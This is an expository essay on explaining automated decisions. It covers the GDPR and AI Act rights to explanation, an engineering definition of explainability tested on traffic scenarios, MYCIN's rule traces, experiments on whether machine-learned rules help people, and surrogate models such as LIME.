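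The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, and the legal question was what that phrase means. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had argued in 2017 that the regulation contains no right to explanation of such decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 27 February 2025 that the GDPR does give people "a genuine right to an explanation" of the mechanism and its result. The firm must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" in a concise and intelligible form, and may not use the complexity of the calculation as an excuse.

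In the Court's view, neither merely sending a complex formula nor describing every step in detail satisfies this requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The table agrees for most applicants, although the invented formula above is far simpler than the ones the judges had in mind. The judges also suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her personal data would have led to a different result. The fifth reply gives the loan applicant this kind of information.

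The words "actually applied" amount to an accuracy condition, and "intelligible" to part of communicative effectiveness. The Court of Justice of the European Union requires the firm to describe its procedure so that CK can understand which of her data it used. It does not require that she in particular has understood the description or feels that her search is over. This standard is more workable than one that depends on private knowledge, because a judge can read the reply and decide whether it meets the standard.

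The purpose also differs, because for the judges an explanation exists mainly to let a person express her point of view and contest the decision. Besold and Uckelman mention that a user should be able to point out where a system's reasoning went wrong, but they think an explainable system doesn't strictly need communication from the user back to the system, which is how the applicant in the loan case gets her money.

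The ruling also addresses who should check the accuracy of the firm's reply, which the four conditions do not cover. The applicant has only the reply, and a firm may refuse to show her more because it says its method is a trade secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the firm must then give the allegedly secret information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests involved and decides how much the applicant may see. The judges found Austria's rule, which normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake, incompatible with the GDPR.

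The EU's AI Act contains a second right, which covers decisions people make with a machine's help. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, "Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making", applies to people subject to a decision that an organisation bases on output from a high-risk AI system. Mondaq's *IA Act banque et assurance* notes that the Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes systems that assess a person's creditworthiness, except those that detect financial fraud. A customer who believes such a decision has harmed her rights may be entitled to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Dziennik.pl's *Bank oceni klienta dzięki AI. Algorytm sprawdzi Twoje dochody i historię płatności*, a Polish article on bank lending, adds that citing "internal criteria" may not be enough if the customer doesn't learn which data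 were decisive and how she can correct a mistake.

The date from which people can use this right is less clear. Under *Article 113*, the Act generally applies from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which now apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027. It does not amend Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, so going by the text, the right has applied since 2 August 2026.

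But Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the legislators postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. They also rewrote the transitional rule for older systems. If a high-risk system was already in use before the postponed date, the Act will apply to its operators only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Read literally, this exempts a private bank's existing scoring program from Article 86 until somebody significantly redesigns it after December 2027, though a court might read the provisions differently. For now, an applicant refused a loan by a bank's program alone has a much firmer claim under the GDPR.

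## A 2026 definition for engineers, tested on a road junction

An engineer has to decide in advance what a program will tell people, whereas a judge can assess a bank's reply after the refusal. The engineer's description must be precise enough for a colleague to build from and a tester to check. Software engineers treat explainability as a *non-functional requirement*, like security or ease of use, because it concerns how well a system does its job rather than what the job is. According to *From Quality Properties to Practice* (2026), a paper on writing such requirements, each one should specify who needs the explanation, in which context, in what form and detail, and how to verify it.

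Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, propose a definition that they hope will be a starting point for technical standards. They test it on two imagined journeys, both involving a system that manages traffic at an urban junction. Alice is riding to work in a self-driving car when the system tells her that roadworks on her usual route make another way faster. The car then changes course. Bob is driving an emergency vehicle to the hospital and can't see what is happening at the junction ahead, so he asks the system how to get through quickly and safely.

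### How the definition developed

The line of definitions begins with *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (Bohlender and Köhl, 2019). In its example, a navigation system takes a driver off the motorway and back on at the next opportunity because it has received a message, which she hasn't, about an accident on the stretch in between. The message log contains the reason, but an ordinary driver couldn't read it, whereas an accident symbol on the map might be enough. Bohlender and Köhl therefore distinguish information from the form that represents it. A representation explains X to a target group if and only if processing it *makes* any representative agent of that group understand X, and merely thinking that one understands doesn't count. A representative agent has the knowledge and abilities typical of the group, so one driver who can't read maps doesn't disqualify the symbol.

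*Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement* (Köhl, Baum and colleagues, 2019) added the particular aspect of X that a person comes to understand and the context in which she processes the information. *Exploring Explainability* (Chazette, Brunotte and Speith, 2021), which reviewed 229 papers, changed the verb to *enables*, so that the information enables an addressee to understand. Chazette's 2023 dissertation weakened this to *contributes to* the addressee's understanding. *A Conceptual Framework for Explainability Requirements in Software-Intensive Systems* (Bersani, Camilli and colleagues, 2023) defines an explanation as making X interpretable by a target group.

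In 2024 Schwammberger, Mirandola and Wenninghoff added a goal to the definition. *Explain It for Safety*, by Schwammberger, Rakow and colleagues, applies that version to a self-driving car that may have to swerve round an obstacle into the path of another car. The goal might be to make the self-driving car's passengers trust it more, or to make the oncoming car aware of the conflict, so a machine can also receive an explanation.

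Leue and colleagues keep the target group, the context and the goal, choose Chazette's weaker verb, and fold the aspect into the explanandum. In their first version, an explanation is a piece of information, I, that contributes to somebody's understanding of an explanandum, X. That person, R, represents a target group, G, and the explanation has a context, C, and a goal, θ. For Alice's message, the variables come out roughly like this:

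- **I:** there are roadworks on the usual route, and another is faster.
- **X:** the change of route.
- **R and G:** a passenger with the knowledge typical of people who ride in self-driving cars.
- **C:** the car, the traffic, the time of day and the people involved.
- **θ:** to save her time and the effort of working out the problem herself.

"Makes her understand" requires one message to produce understanding by itself. "Contributes to" allows for the several questions people often ask before they understand something, but it also counts nearly anything relevant as an explanation. For example, "Traffic is often heavier on Tuesdays" would contribute a little to Alice's understanding of the detour. It is also unclear who R is. Bohlender and Köhl meant a typical member of the group, but Leue and colleagues give the owner of a particular coffee machine as an example. If R is a real person,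 such as Alice, the message has to help her. Otherwise it can count as an explanation for passengers in general and still leave her baffled.

The goal doesn't have to be the user's either. For the coffee machine, Leue and colleagues mention goals such as consumer satisfaction, trust and fewer production delays. A manufacturer could choose any of these without asking the user.

Their definition of an explainable system separates the system that explains from the system it explains. A man gives up on the coffee machine after several failed orders, and later a message in an app explains that the machine was still being cleaned when he ordered. The app is the explaining system, and he reads its message in a different context from the one in which his orders failed. If the machine itself had displayed the message, it would have been self-explainable. Leue and colleagues also compare the time of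 an explanation with the time of its explanandum, and allow the explanation to come first, at the same moment or later. Alice's message comes after the system has found the faster route and before the car takes it, so it comes after the explanandum if that is the choice of route, and before it if that is the turn.

### Ten requirements

The system also has to meet requirements, which Leue and colleagues number R0 to R9. (They have nothing to do with Hempel and Oppenheim's R1 to R4.)

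| Requirement | What it asks for | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| R0 Explainability | The system is explainable to the target group in the context | must |
| R1 Producibility | The explaining system has the means to produce an explanation | must |
| R2 Understandability | The information contributes to the group's understanding | must |
| R3 Presentation | The group can comprehend the form | must |
| R4 Content | The group can interpret the meaning | must |
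| R5 Correctness | The explanation follows from provably correct models of the system and its context | must |
| R6 Goodness | The explanation is correct and measurably helps the group understand | must |
| R7 Timing | The system can explain before, during or after the event | should |
| R8 Scope | The system can explain one case or its behaviour in general | should |
| R9 Modelability | Engineers can model the user, the context, the explained system and the explanation | should |

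The list condenses a bachelor's thesis, *Validation of the MAB-EX Framework through Requirements Analysis and a Case Study* (Leue, 2025). Leue collected 77 requirements from the literature and derived another 21 from user stories about a traffic management system. He noted that a system could explain itself without meeting all 77, though its explanations would probably be worse.

"Must" doesn't quite mean "necessary" in the condensed list either. Leue and colleagues call the list a minimal set for building explainable systems, yet they deny that R5 and R6 are necessary for something to be an explanation. R9, which covers building models of the system and its context, is only a "should". But by their account R5 depends on R9, because explanations are deduced from those models, so engineers who must meet R5 must also build them.

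The weaker wording suits R7 better. Bob needs his answer before he reaches the junction, because even a perfect one would be useless to him afterwards. But R7 concerns whether the system can *vary* its timing. A device used only by ambulance drivers approaching a junction would not need this ability, because it could always explain beforehand. Badly timed explanations can also do harm, since Chazette and colleagues found that explanations may create a safety risk by distracting people at critical moments.

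### Why "provably correct" enters the definition

In the story, the system answers Bob with a route drawn in his vehicle's navigation display, plus live pictures of the junction so that he can check it. Alice gets a notification she didn't ask for. Leue and colleagues infer from the contrast that a system must be able to adapt its presentation and timing while running. They also conclude from Bob's case that correctness is essential. He wants to cross safely and has to trust the system, so it must be able to prove that its information is correct.

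They therefore redefine an explanation as "provably correct" information that "measurably" contributes to the representative's understanding, and leave the rest of the definition unchanged. They write in their conclusion that these additions are "not necessary for explanations", but that they included them because explanations based on false information are undesirable.

Whatever a definition requires is a necessary condition, so they can't put a requirement in the definition and also say it isn't necessary. Schwammberger (2024), in *From Explanation Correctness to Explanation Goodness*, had avoided the problem by requiring correctness and measurable help only of *good* explanations, which left room for bad ones. Under the revised definition, a bad explanation isn't an explanation, so a tester who catches a car giving false reasons would have to report that it gives no explanations. R5 would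 also rule nothing out, because every explanation would meet it by definition. If the aim is to stop engineers from building systems that mislead people, R5 was already enough.

### What a proof about a road can establish

The proof has to start from a model. In Schwammberger's account, engineers extract a tree that links each action to its possible reasons from the documents they used to build the system, such as diagrams of its possible states. Her example is a robot vacuum cleaner. One path through the tree reads because(C, and(x₂, y₂)), which a further step turns into a sentence saying that the robot made an emergency stop because an obstacle was in the way and a sensor was obscured. The machine-readable version counts as correct if it can be deduced from provably correct models of the system and descriptions of its surroundings.

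For the robot that stopped at the rug, an engineer could prove that the controller halts the wheels whenever the infrared reading falls below the set level. To conclude that "it stopped because of an edge", the engineer also needs the premise that readings this low occur only at edges. That premise is about the robot's surroundings, and it is false in any room with a rug dark enough to produce such a reading.

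Leue and colleagues admit that context models are a problem because they idealise, and advise choosing them carefully. This leaves two ways to read R5. If the context model itself has to be provably correct, hardly any message about a road will ever be an explanation, and Alice's won't be. If the message only has to follow from whatever model the system has, false messages qualify. Suppose the road crew finished last night and nobody has updated the database. "There are roadworks on your usual route" still follows from the system's model and correctly reports why the car turned off, but the road is clear. Similarly, if a junction camera misses a cyclist, the system can deduce from its model that Bob's lane is empty. Schwammberger and colleagues discuss a similar mistake, in which a car does not make room for another because it wrongly takes the edge of its lane to be slippery.

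It would be more realistic to require proof about the system and something less than proof about its surroundings. Even proof about the system may be unrealistic when part of it is a neural network, and Schwammberger lists probabilistic AI among the challenges still to overcome. *Correct Explanations and How to Define Them* (2025) instead measures correctness by how well an explanation fits a learned model's inputs and outputs, which doesn't require a specification of the model's internals.

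Relying on deduction also brings back the flagpole problem. If the car leaves its usual route only when the database reports a delay there, we can deduce the report from the turn, though the turn doesn't explain the report. Schwammberger's tree avoids this because engineers build it by looking for the causes of each action. But correctness is defined only in terms of deduction, so someone who applied the definition without the tree could explain a cause by its effect.

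"Measurably" is easier to defend. Chazette and colleagues recommend questionnaires or usability tests. Bob can't fill in a questionnaire while driving to the hospital, but engineers can test the display on other ambulance drivers beforehand. They would then know that it helps drivers like Bob, which is probably as much as a standard can demand.

Nobody has run such a test here. Leue and colleagues wrote both scenarios themselves, including Bob's need for correct information. They acknowledge that they have few cases and that their analysis may be subjective. The scenarios can illustrate the requirements, but they can't show that real passengers or drivers need them. Claims without empirical support are common in the field. *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021) gathered more than 100 publications claiming that explainability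 would bring benefits such as trust or fairness, and only a minority offered empirical evidence.

Bob's answer is also a strange example of an explanation. He asks how to cross and gets a route, but not the reason it is safer than another. Bohlender and Köhl had warned about such cases, giving the example of an engineer who receives the fix for a bug and may be able to repair the program without understanding the bug. The live pictures help Bob understand more, since he can see the blocked lane, but they are the part of the answer that isn't deduced from a model.

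### A model that lets the user object

Baber, McCormick and Apperly (2022), in *A Human-Centred Process Model for Explainable AI*, also look for a minimal set of features that define an explanation, but they begin with two people talking. The explainer and the listener each have a *situation model*, made up of the features of the situation they notice. Each also has a view of *relevance*, or why those features matter. A person may find a single feature relevant, a cluster of features, a belief that allows predictions, or a policy that links situations to actions. Explaining means bringing the two situation models and the two views of relevance closer, often so that the listener will act.

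They illustrate this with an exercise for intelligence analysts. Several reports mention boxes, whose contents are described as "machine parts" in one report, "electricals" in another and white powder in a third. An analyst who thinks all the boxes hold the powder can point to the three descriptions, but a colleague may read the same words and not find them suspicious. The analyst then has to explain why the descriptions matter, and the colleague can dispute either the features or their relevance.

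Baber and colleagues think few AI systems support this. A display of the rules behind a loan decision may show which ones the applicant failed, but it isn't clear whether anyone can ask what would happen if she changed something. They similarly criticize approaches that treat explaining as sending the machine's view to a passive recipient, and compare one of these to Hempel and Oppenheim's deduction from laws. R5 has the same structure. Leue and colleagues describe explaining as a two-way exchange, but neither version of their definition requires one. If Alice had planned to stop at a chemist's on her usual route, she would need to tell the system that the fastest way isn't the one she wants.

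Unlike the two scenarios, the process model has some experimental support, from an earlier study that Baber and colleagues reinterpret. In 2017 Morar and Baber asked people to control traffic joining a motorway, using a map and a chart of traffic density and flow. When density was high, they were to reduce a high rate of flow or increase a low one, and otherwise do nothing. A computer offered its own solution, which was sometimes wrong, and people could revise their answers before submitting them. They often failed to notice that the computer was referring to a different ramp or had misread the chart. Baber and colleagues consider this especially troublesome when a computer is right more than 80 per cent of the time but not always, because people then have to check each suggestion closely. The experiment supports R5's emphasis on correctness, and also shows that a chance to disagree with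 the computer doesn't help much if people miss its mistakes.

The experiment doesn't show that their set of features is minimal. Alice could read a roadside sign and learn why her car turned off, even though she can't negotiate with a sign, and Bob has no time to negotiate. Baber and colleagues seem to allow for this, since they say different situations call for different types of explanation and advice should be actionable "where necessary". Their features describe a good conversation about a decision better than they define an explanation.

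### The junction judged by the 2018 conditions

Both sets partly overlap with communicative effectiveness, Besold and Uckelman's condition that the user can act better on what she understands. Baber and colleagues' set is closer, because their explanations often lead to an action. Leue and colleagues require only that an explanation contribute to understanding, and the goal they attach to this may be the maker's rather than the user's. Neither set includes epistemic satisfaction, the user's impression that her search is over. Bohlender and Köhl's reason for discounting a mere feeling of understanding seems sound, since a passenger can feel she understands a false message.

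The sharpest conflict is over accuracy and truth. Besold and Uckelman require enough of each, and the revised definition of Leue and colleagues requires proof. Baber and colleagues require neither. They doubt that people and machines share a fully defined "ground truth", and their guidelines call for beliefs that are plausible and relevant to the situation. A plausible story about nonexistent roadworks could still bring Alice's view into line with the system's.

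Alice's message probably meets all four conditions if the roadworks are real and the system did choose the route because of them. She can stop wondering about the detour and tell her office when she will arrive. If the database is out of date, the message still describes the system accurately but fails truth sufficiency, as the bank's reply about the missed payment did. The same remedy would work here, with the message saying "The traffic database reports roadworks."

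The answer Bob gets also passes, if the system represents the junction correctly. He can drive better, the display shows the route the system actually computed, and he has what he asked for. But if he wants to know why he should take that route, the line on the display fails accuracy sufficiency because it shows the system's choice but not what produced it. He would also need a sentence such as "The left lane is blocked, and we are holding the cross traffic at red."

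## Rule traces from the medical program MYCIN

Edward Shortliffe and his colleagues built MYCIN at Stanford University in the 1970s to identify the bacteria causing a serious infection and recommend antibiotics. Unlike Bob's display, MYCIN could print the rules behind its conclusions. People had written these rules by hand, drawing on what medical experts told them. A doctor answered a series of questions about her patient, and could type WHY to see what a question was for, or ask HOW the program had reached a conclusion. Scott, Clancey and colleagues argue in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that people are more likely to accept advice from a program that can explain its actions.

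### Question 23

Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, reproduces part of a consultation about a patient called J. Smith, who has bacterial meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. MYCIN has only circumstantial evidence about which bacterium is responsible, such as the drugs the patient takes. Three rules matter here, slightly shortened:

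- **Rule 543.** If the patient has bacterial meningitis, the evidence is only circumstantial and the patient is on corticosteroids, the cause may be *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas*.
- **Rule 395.** If the patient is not immunosuppressed, the patient has not received corticosteroids (1.0).
- **Rule 343.** If the patient is not a compromised host, the patient is not immunosuppressed (1.0).

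Corticosteroids are anti-inflammatory drugs that weaken the immune system, and a compromised host is somebody with weakened defences against infection. The numbers are certainty factors, which measure how strongly a rule supports its conclusion. If two rules support the same bacterium with factors x and y, MYCIN combines them as x + y(1 − x). Rule 535 gives *E. coli* a factor of 0.2 when an adult patient is an alcoholic. If that patient were also on corticosteroids, the combined factor for *E. coli* would be 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.52.

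MYCIN works backwards from its goal. To identify the bacterium responsible, it tries Rule 543, which depends on whether J. Smith is on steroids. Rule 395 could settle that, but it depends on whether the patient is immunosuppressed. Rule 343 could settle that in turn, but it depends on whether the patient is a compromised host, so MYCIN prompts the doctor for this in question 23.

When the doctor types WHY, MYCIN prints Rule 343. If she types WHY again, it prints Rule 395, and the third time it prints Rule 543 and lists the conditions it has already established. She then answers no, and MYCIN makes its inferences in the opposite direction. The patient is not a compromised host, so not immunosuppressed, and so not on steroids, and Rule 543 does not apply.

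In a session after the consultation, the user asks how MYCIN knew that the patient had not received steroids. MYCIN cites Rule 395 and refers to question 23. As with the flagpole and its shadow, the inference runs from effect to cause, since the rule concludes that the patient had not received steroids from the absence of immunosuppression. This is still the right kind of answer, because the user asked how MYCIN knew.

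The trace is also a useful explanation. MYCIN never asked the doctor about steroids directly, but if she answered no to question 23 because she had forgotten the patient's tablets, the trace shows her which answer to correct. For a doctor checking the program's work, a rule trace can meet all four of Besold and Uckelman's conditions.

### What a student couldn't learn from the rules

Clancey wanted to use the same rules to teach medical students through a tutoring program called GUIDON. He was surprised by how little MYCIN's explanations could help them.

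One problem was that MYCIN could interpret WHY in only one way. It looked for the rule that needed the information and the goal that the rule served. A student who has just read Rule 543 is more likely to wonder why steroids should point to *E. coli*. Steroids impair the body's control over bacteria that normally live in it, including *E. coli*, but MYCIN had no record of this. Randall Davis, who developed the explanation facility, had already pointed out that it lacked the knowledge to answer other kinds of WHY.

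The rule that first puzzled Clancey looks even simpler: if the patient is under eight, don't prescribe tetracycline. In April 1975 he wrote an essay asking why this rule was so hard to understand, as he recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993). The rule leaves out the steps that justify it. The antibiotic settles in a child's growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, and people object to blackened teeth. When Clancey and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules they followed every day, the physicians very often couldn't, or did so only slowly and tentatively. The intermediate steps stay the same from patient to patient, so an experienced doctor doesn't need to go through them.

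The rules also left out strategy, a doctor's plan for deciding what to consider next. MYCIN tried its rules in numerical order, which was the order in which someone had entered them. It checked for alcoholism before steroids because rule 535 comes before rule 543, and a student who copied that order would learn nothing about diagnosis. Besides meningitis and alcoholism, rule 535 requires the patient to be over 17, but only so that MYCIN doesn't ask whether a child is an alcoholic. The trace prints this condition in the same form as the medical evidence, so a student could mistake it for evidence.

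Even the certainty factors are hard to interpret because, according to Clancey, those in causal rules generally mix how probable a diagnosis is with how important it is to consider when choosing a treatment. The 0.4 for *E. coli* may partly reflect the danger of missing it, but a reader can't tell how much.

For the student, the trace meets accuracy sufficiency about as fully as any output could, because MYCIN prints the rules it ran. It meets truth sufficiency if those rules are medically sound. But it fails communicative effectiveness if she wants to learn to diagnose. It probably fails epistemic satisfaction too, since she can type WHY until she reaches the top of the chain of rules and still want to know why steroids matter.

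Clancey also gives an example with the opposite fault, an explanation that is communicatively effective but, at least as an account of the mechanism, fails truth sufficiency. Teachers have long told medical students that bacteria eat glucose, so that the students remember to suspect bacterial meningitis when the fluid around the brain and spine is low in glucose. Biologists have discredited this account, but it still works as a mnemonic.

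### NEOMYCIN and XPLAIN

One remedy is to print more of the causal story, but explaining the tetracycline rule in full would soon lead into the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey thinks people are satisfied once an explanation reaches something familiar, such as a patient's wish to avoid black teeth.

He tested the idea with a small program that restated 40 of MYCIN's meningitis rules as steps in the usual course of an infection, in which the organism enters the body, travels to the site, multiplies and causes symptoms. For the alcoholism rule, it printed that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and leaves the patient less able to resist infection. The reader still has to know that the bacterium in question normally lives in the mouth and throat, and that blood carries it from the lungs to the brain's membranes.

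NEOMYCIN, Clancey's rebuilt version of MYCIN, deals mainly with strategy. It keeps medical facts, such as which bacteria are unusual causes of meningitis, separate from general instructions such as "pursue the common causes, then the unusual ones". When it reaches the unusual causes, it checks whether the patient is a compromised host before it checks particulars such as the white blood cell count, much as a physician would. A tutor can state this plan to a student and show how it applies to another disease. For the rebuild, the people who wrote the original rules had to spend many hours helping to work out what each condition was for.

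William Swartout's XPLAIN, described in 1983, was designed to supply the causes missing from MYCIN's rule traces. Swartout was working on a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is dangerous in excess. He saw that programmers know why each step is there but leave that knowledge out of the code. So he had XPLAIN write the advisory program itself from medical facts and general principles, and record how it derived each step. If a doctor asked why the program needed the patient's calcium level, XPLAIN could use this record to answer that high calcium and digitalis both make the heart more prone to a fatal disturbance of rhythm, so a patient with high calcium needs a smaller dose. A MYCIN-style trace would have shown only that the dose depended on the calcium level.

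Both programs needed people who could supply the causes and strategies. By 1993, Clancey claimed less for such additions. He described them as rationales written after the fact, which help later readers see why somebody wrote a rule and how to improve it but don't prove the rule correct.

### Michie's three grades and a test with invented chemistry

We can find out whether an explanation helps someone by testing her with and without it. Michie's 1988 classification of machine learning, on which Besold and Uckelman drew, requires such a comparison for its top grade. A *weak* learner predicts better as it gets more data. A *strong* learner also expresses what it has learned in symbols, such as rules. An *ultra-strong* learner also teaches this to a person, who then performs better than she would by studying the training data alone. MYCIN doesn't belong on the scale, because people wrote its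 rules. A program that had learned the same rules from patient records would be a strong learner if it printed them, and an ultra-strong learner only if people who read them performed better than they would by studying the records alone.

Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, a paper that Besold co-wrote, turned the third grade into an experiment. They measure how comprehensible something is to a group of people, S, by the average accuracy with which they classify new cases after studying it briefly. If E is the set of training examples and M(E) the program a machine learned from them, ultra-strong learning requires

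C(S, M(E)) > C(S, E).

The participants were 43 cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück, who knew the programming language Prolog. They had to work out when a certain relation held between two substances in an invented chemistry. The relation had the same structure as "grandparent". It held when two links, each of which could be one of two kinds, connected the first substance to the second. A learning program called Metagol had found the four rules that define the relation.

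One group of 22 students first studied the examples alone. Thirteen tried to write down the rule, and one succeeded. Excluding that student, the group averaged 1.76 out of 7 on a test with new cases, then 5.24 on an equivalent test after seeing Metagol's rules. The other 21 students did an unrelated task instead, then saw the rules and averaged 4.33. The difference between 5.24 and 4.33 was not statistically significant.

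The comparison between 1.76 and 4.33 is the cleaner one, because neither group had taken the test before. It may still overstate how much the rules helped students understand the relation. Five of the seven questions asked whether the relation held between two given substances, so a student who guessed on those would have scored about 2.5 on average. The score of 1.76 suggests that many students didn't guess. If so, the rules gave students the confidence to answer as well as the information they needed. The rules were also written in Prolog, so we can infer little from the result about people who can't read code.

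### An explanation that made players worse

In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020), Ai, Muggleton and colleagues asked whether a correct explanation can also do harm. They defined the explanatory effect as the accuracy of people who get the explanation minus the accuracy of people who learn unaided. An explanation is harmful if this difference is negative.

The researchers' first trials used noughts and crosses and showed no consistent effect, partly, they think, because most adults already know the game. So they disguised it as the Island Game, in which a player wins by taking all three territories on an island or three with the same resource. Participants chose moves in 15 positions, went through nine training positions and then chose moves in 15 more. Everybody learned which training moves were right. Half also received an explanation in words and pictures, which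 the researchers derived from rules that a program called MIPlain had learned.

The main analysis covers 58 people recruited online, 29 in each group, whose first scores were neither very high nor very low. In the table, a "pair" means two of a player's three winning territories with the third still free.

| Position | What the learned rule requires of the move | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
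| Winnable in one move | It completes an island or a resource | No clear difference |
| Winnable in two | It leaves the player with two pairs and the opponent with none | Better than learning alone (p = 0.028) |
| Winnable in three | It makes one pair, and after the opponent blocks it the player can still win in two | Scores fell (p = 0.005) |

A second sample, of students at Bamberg, showed no significant effect. However, the researchers analysed the scores of nine students, and only two of them had learned without explanations.

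Ai and colleagues account for the pattern with a "cognitive window", which has two limits. One is on how complicated a rule people can take in. The idea goes back to Michie, who, according to *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (2023), described a "human window" of comprehension that the brain's capacity for computation and storage sets. Ai and colleagues put a number on it by treating the learner as someone who searches through possible rules. With m rule templates, p basic concepts and at most j conditions in each clause, the number of possible programs with n clauses is

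B = mⁿ × p^((1+j)n).

MIPlain had four templates, two concepts and two conditions, so each extra clause multiplies the number of possible programs by 32. Two clauses allow 1,024 programs, four allow about a million, and the seven in the rule for winning in three allow about 34 billion. These figures suggest how quickly a rule can become too much to take in, although nobody consciously searches through the programs. Ai and colleagues think the players absorbed only part of the long rule and then played worse with that part than they would have without it.

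The other limit is that a rule has to take less mental work to apply than solving the problem without it. A player looking for a win in one move might as well look at the board.

The evidence for the first limit is somewhat circular, because Ai and colleagues estimated how many clauses people could handle from what the same participants wrote about their strategies. Showing that the window predicts anything would require a new group and a different game. The harm doesn't depend on the window, though, and it matters for the four conditions. The explanation for winning in three was true and reported the learned rule correctly, but it left people less able to act than no explanation would have.

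### Understanding, or a useful hint?

A gain in performance doesn't prove understanding. A player who is told to "take the northern island" makes a better next move but learns nothing about the game. Both experiments partly guard against this by testing people on new cases, where a hint about an earlier case is of little use.

But people can also apply a general rule without knowing what it means. In an earlier experiment by Muggleton and colleagues, 78 students read short programs with meaningless names and answered seven questions about each. Those who recognised the program for "grandparent" averaged 6.56. Those who gave it a wrong name still averaged 5.04, although some of their names, such as "grandfather", were close. The students could probably work straight from the text, since the page with the first question showed the program again, even though the definition of comprehensibility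 requires people to answer without another look at it.

The Island Game produced similar results. Ai and colleagues asked some players to explain their moves in writing, and graded an answer as good if it covered every part of the learned rule clearly and in order. For positions winnable in two moves, where the explanation had helped, online players who had received it gave 2 good answers out of 37, and those who had learned alone gave 1 out of 33. People paid to do short tasks online may not bother to write much, and the researchers deliberately asked about wrong and hesitant moves. Still, most of these players could not or did not state the strategy that the explanation had taught.

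Asking people whether they understand is no better. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), a successor to the 2018 paper, warns that how well people know the subject may bias their answers, and it too relies on how well they predict. It concludes that explanations written by large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are not yet enough to teach people a strategy for active learning, in which the learner chooses which examples to learn from. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) still recommends Michie's third grade as a central aim for programs that make scientific discoveries, and says different scientists may need different explanations.

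These experiments also measure something slightly different from communicative effectiveness. They test whether a person has learned about chemistry or a game, whereas Besold and Uckelman's user has to deal better with a *system*. The two coincide only while the system is right. The refused loan applicant needs to know what this program will do if she pays off her card, not how to judge credit risks in general. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a 2019 review for the American defence research agency DARPA, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues see promise in asking people to predict a system's decisions and then interviewing them. That would suit her case better, and the interview might show whether she was guessing.

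The choice of test cases matters just as much. A student who memorises MYCIN's tetracycline rule will prescribe correctly for nearly every child she sees, and would probably do better than a classmate who had only read old prescriptions. If the test uses only these ordinary cases, the rule is communicatively effective even without the reason behind it. But Clancey imagines a child whose infection may be fatal, for whom a doctor might have to prescribe tetracycline despite the damage to the teeth. The student can recognise that case only if somebody has told her what the rule is for, so a test of her understanding has to include it.

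## Simple models that stand in for complex ones

Unlike MYCIN, a neural network has no rules to print. Engineers therefore often build a simpler program that imitates the network, called a *surrogate model*, and show people that instead. A bank that uses a network to decide on loans could fit a few yes-or-no questions to the network's decisions and take its reasons for refusals from those questions.

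### Fitting a tree to a network

To imitate the whole network, an engineer runs it on several thousand applications. She then fits a decision tree to the network's answers rather than to the record of who later repaid. The tree is a flow chart of questions such as "Has the applicant used more than 80 per cent of her card limit?", and she keeps it short so that people can read it. Because the tree predicts what the network will do, a perfect surrogate reproduces the network's mistakes too.

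*Fidelity* measures how good the imitation is. In its simplest form it is the share of cases in which the surrogate and the model give the same output. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, define it more generally as

(1/N) × Σ L(B(xᵢ), E(xᵢ)),

where B is the opaque model, E the surrogate, and L a measure of how well their outputs match on case xᵢ. If L is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, the formula gives the simple share. The engineer should compute it on applications that she didn't use to fit the tree, because a large enough tree can memorise the ones she did.

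### LIME, a surrogate for one decision

A decision tree short enough to read often can't match a neural network's outputs on every input. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presents LIME, a method that uses a simple model to imitate a complex one near a single input. LIME needs only the complex model's outputs, so it works on any classifier.

One of their examples is a program that decides whether a message from an internet newsgroup is about Christianity or atheism. LIME makes many copies of the message with words removed at random, runs the program on each copy and records the probability it returns. It then looks for a simple model that reproduces those probabilities, and gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. Formally, the explanation of case x is

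ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ].

Here f is the program, G a family of simple models and g one member of it. L measures how badly g imitates f near x, and Ω how complicated g is. For a model that adds up a weight for each word present, Ribeiro and colleagues use

L = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))², with πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²),

where z is an altered copy, z′ the list of words left in it, D the distance between the copy and the original, and σ a setting for how quickly distant copies lose influence. Ω is infinite if g uses more than K words, which caps the length of the explanation at K.

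The newsgroup program correctly classified 94 per cent of the messages its developers had held back for testing. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. A rough surrogate is good enough for an engineer looking for this sort of fault, because she can check the data and loses only an afternoon if the alarm is false.

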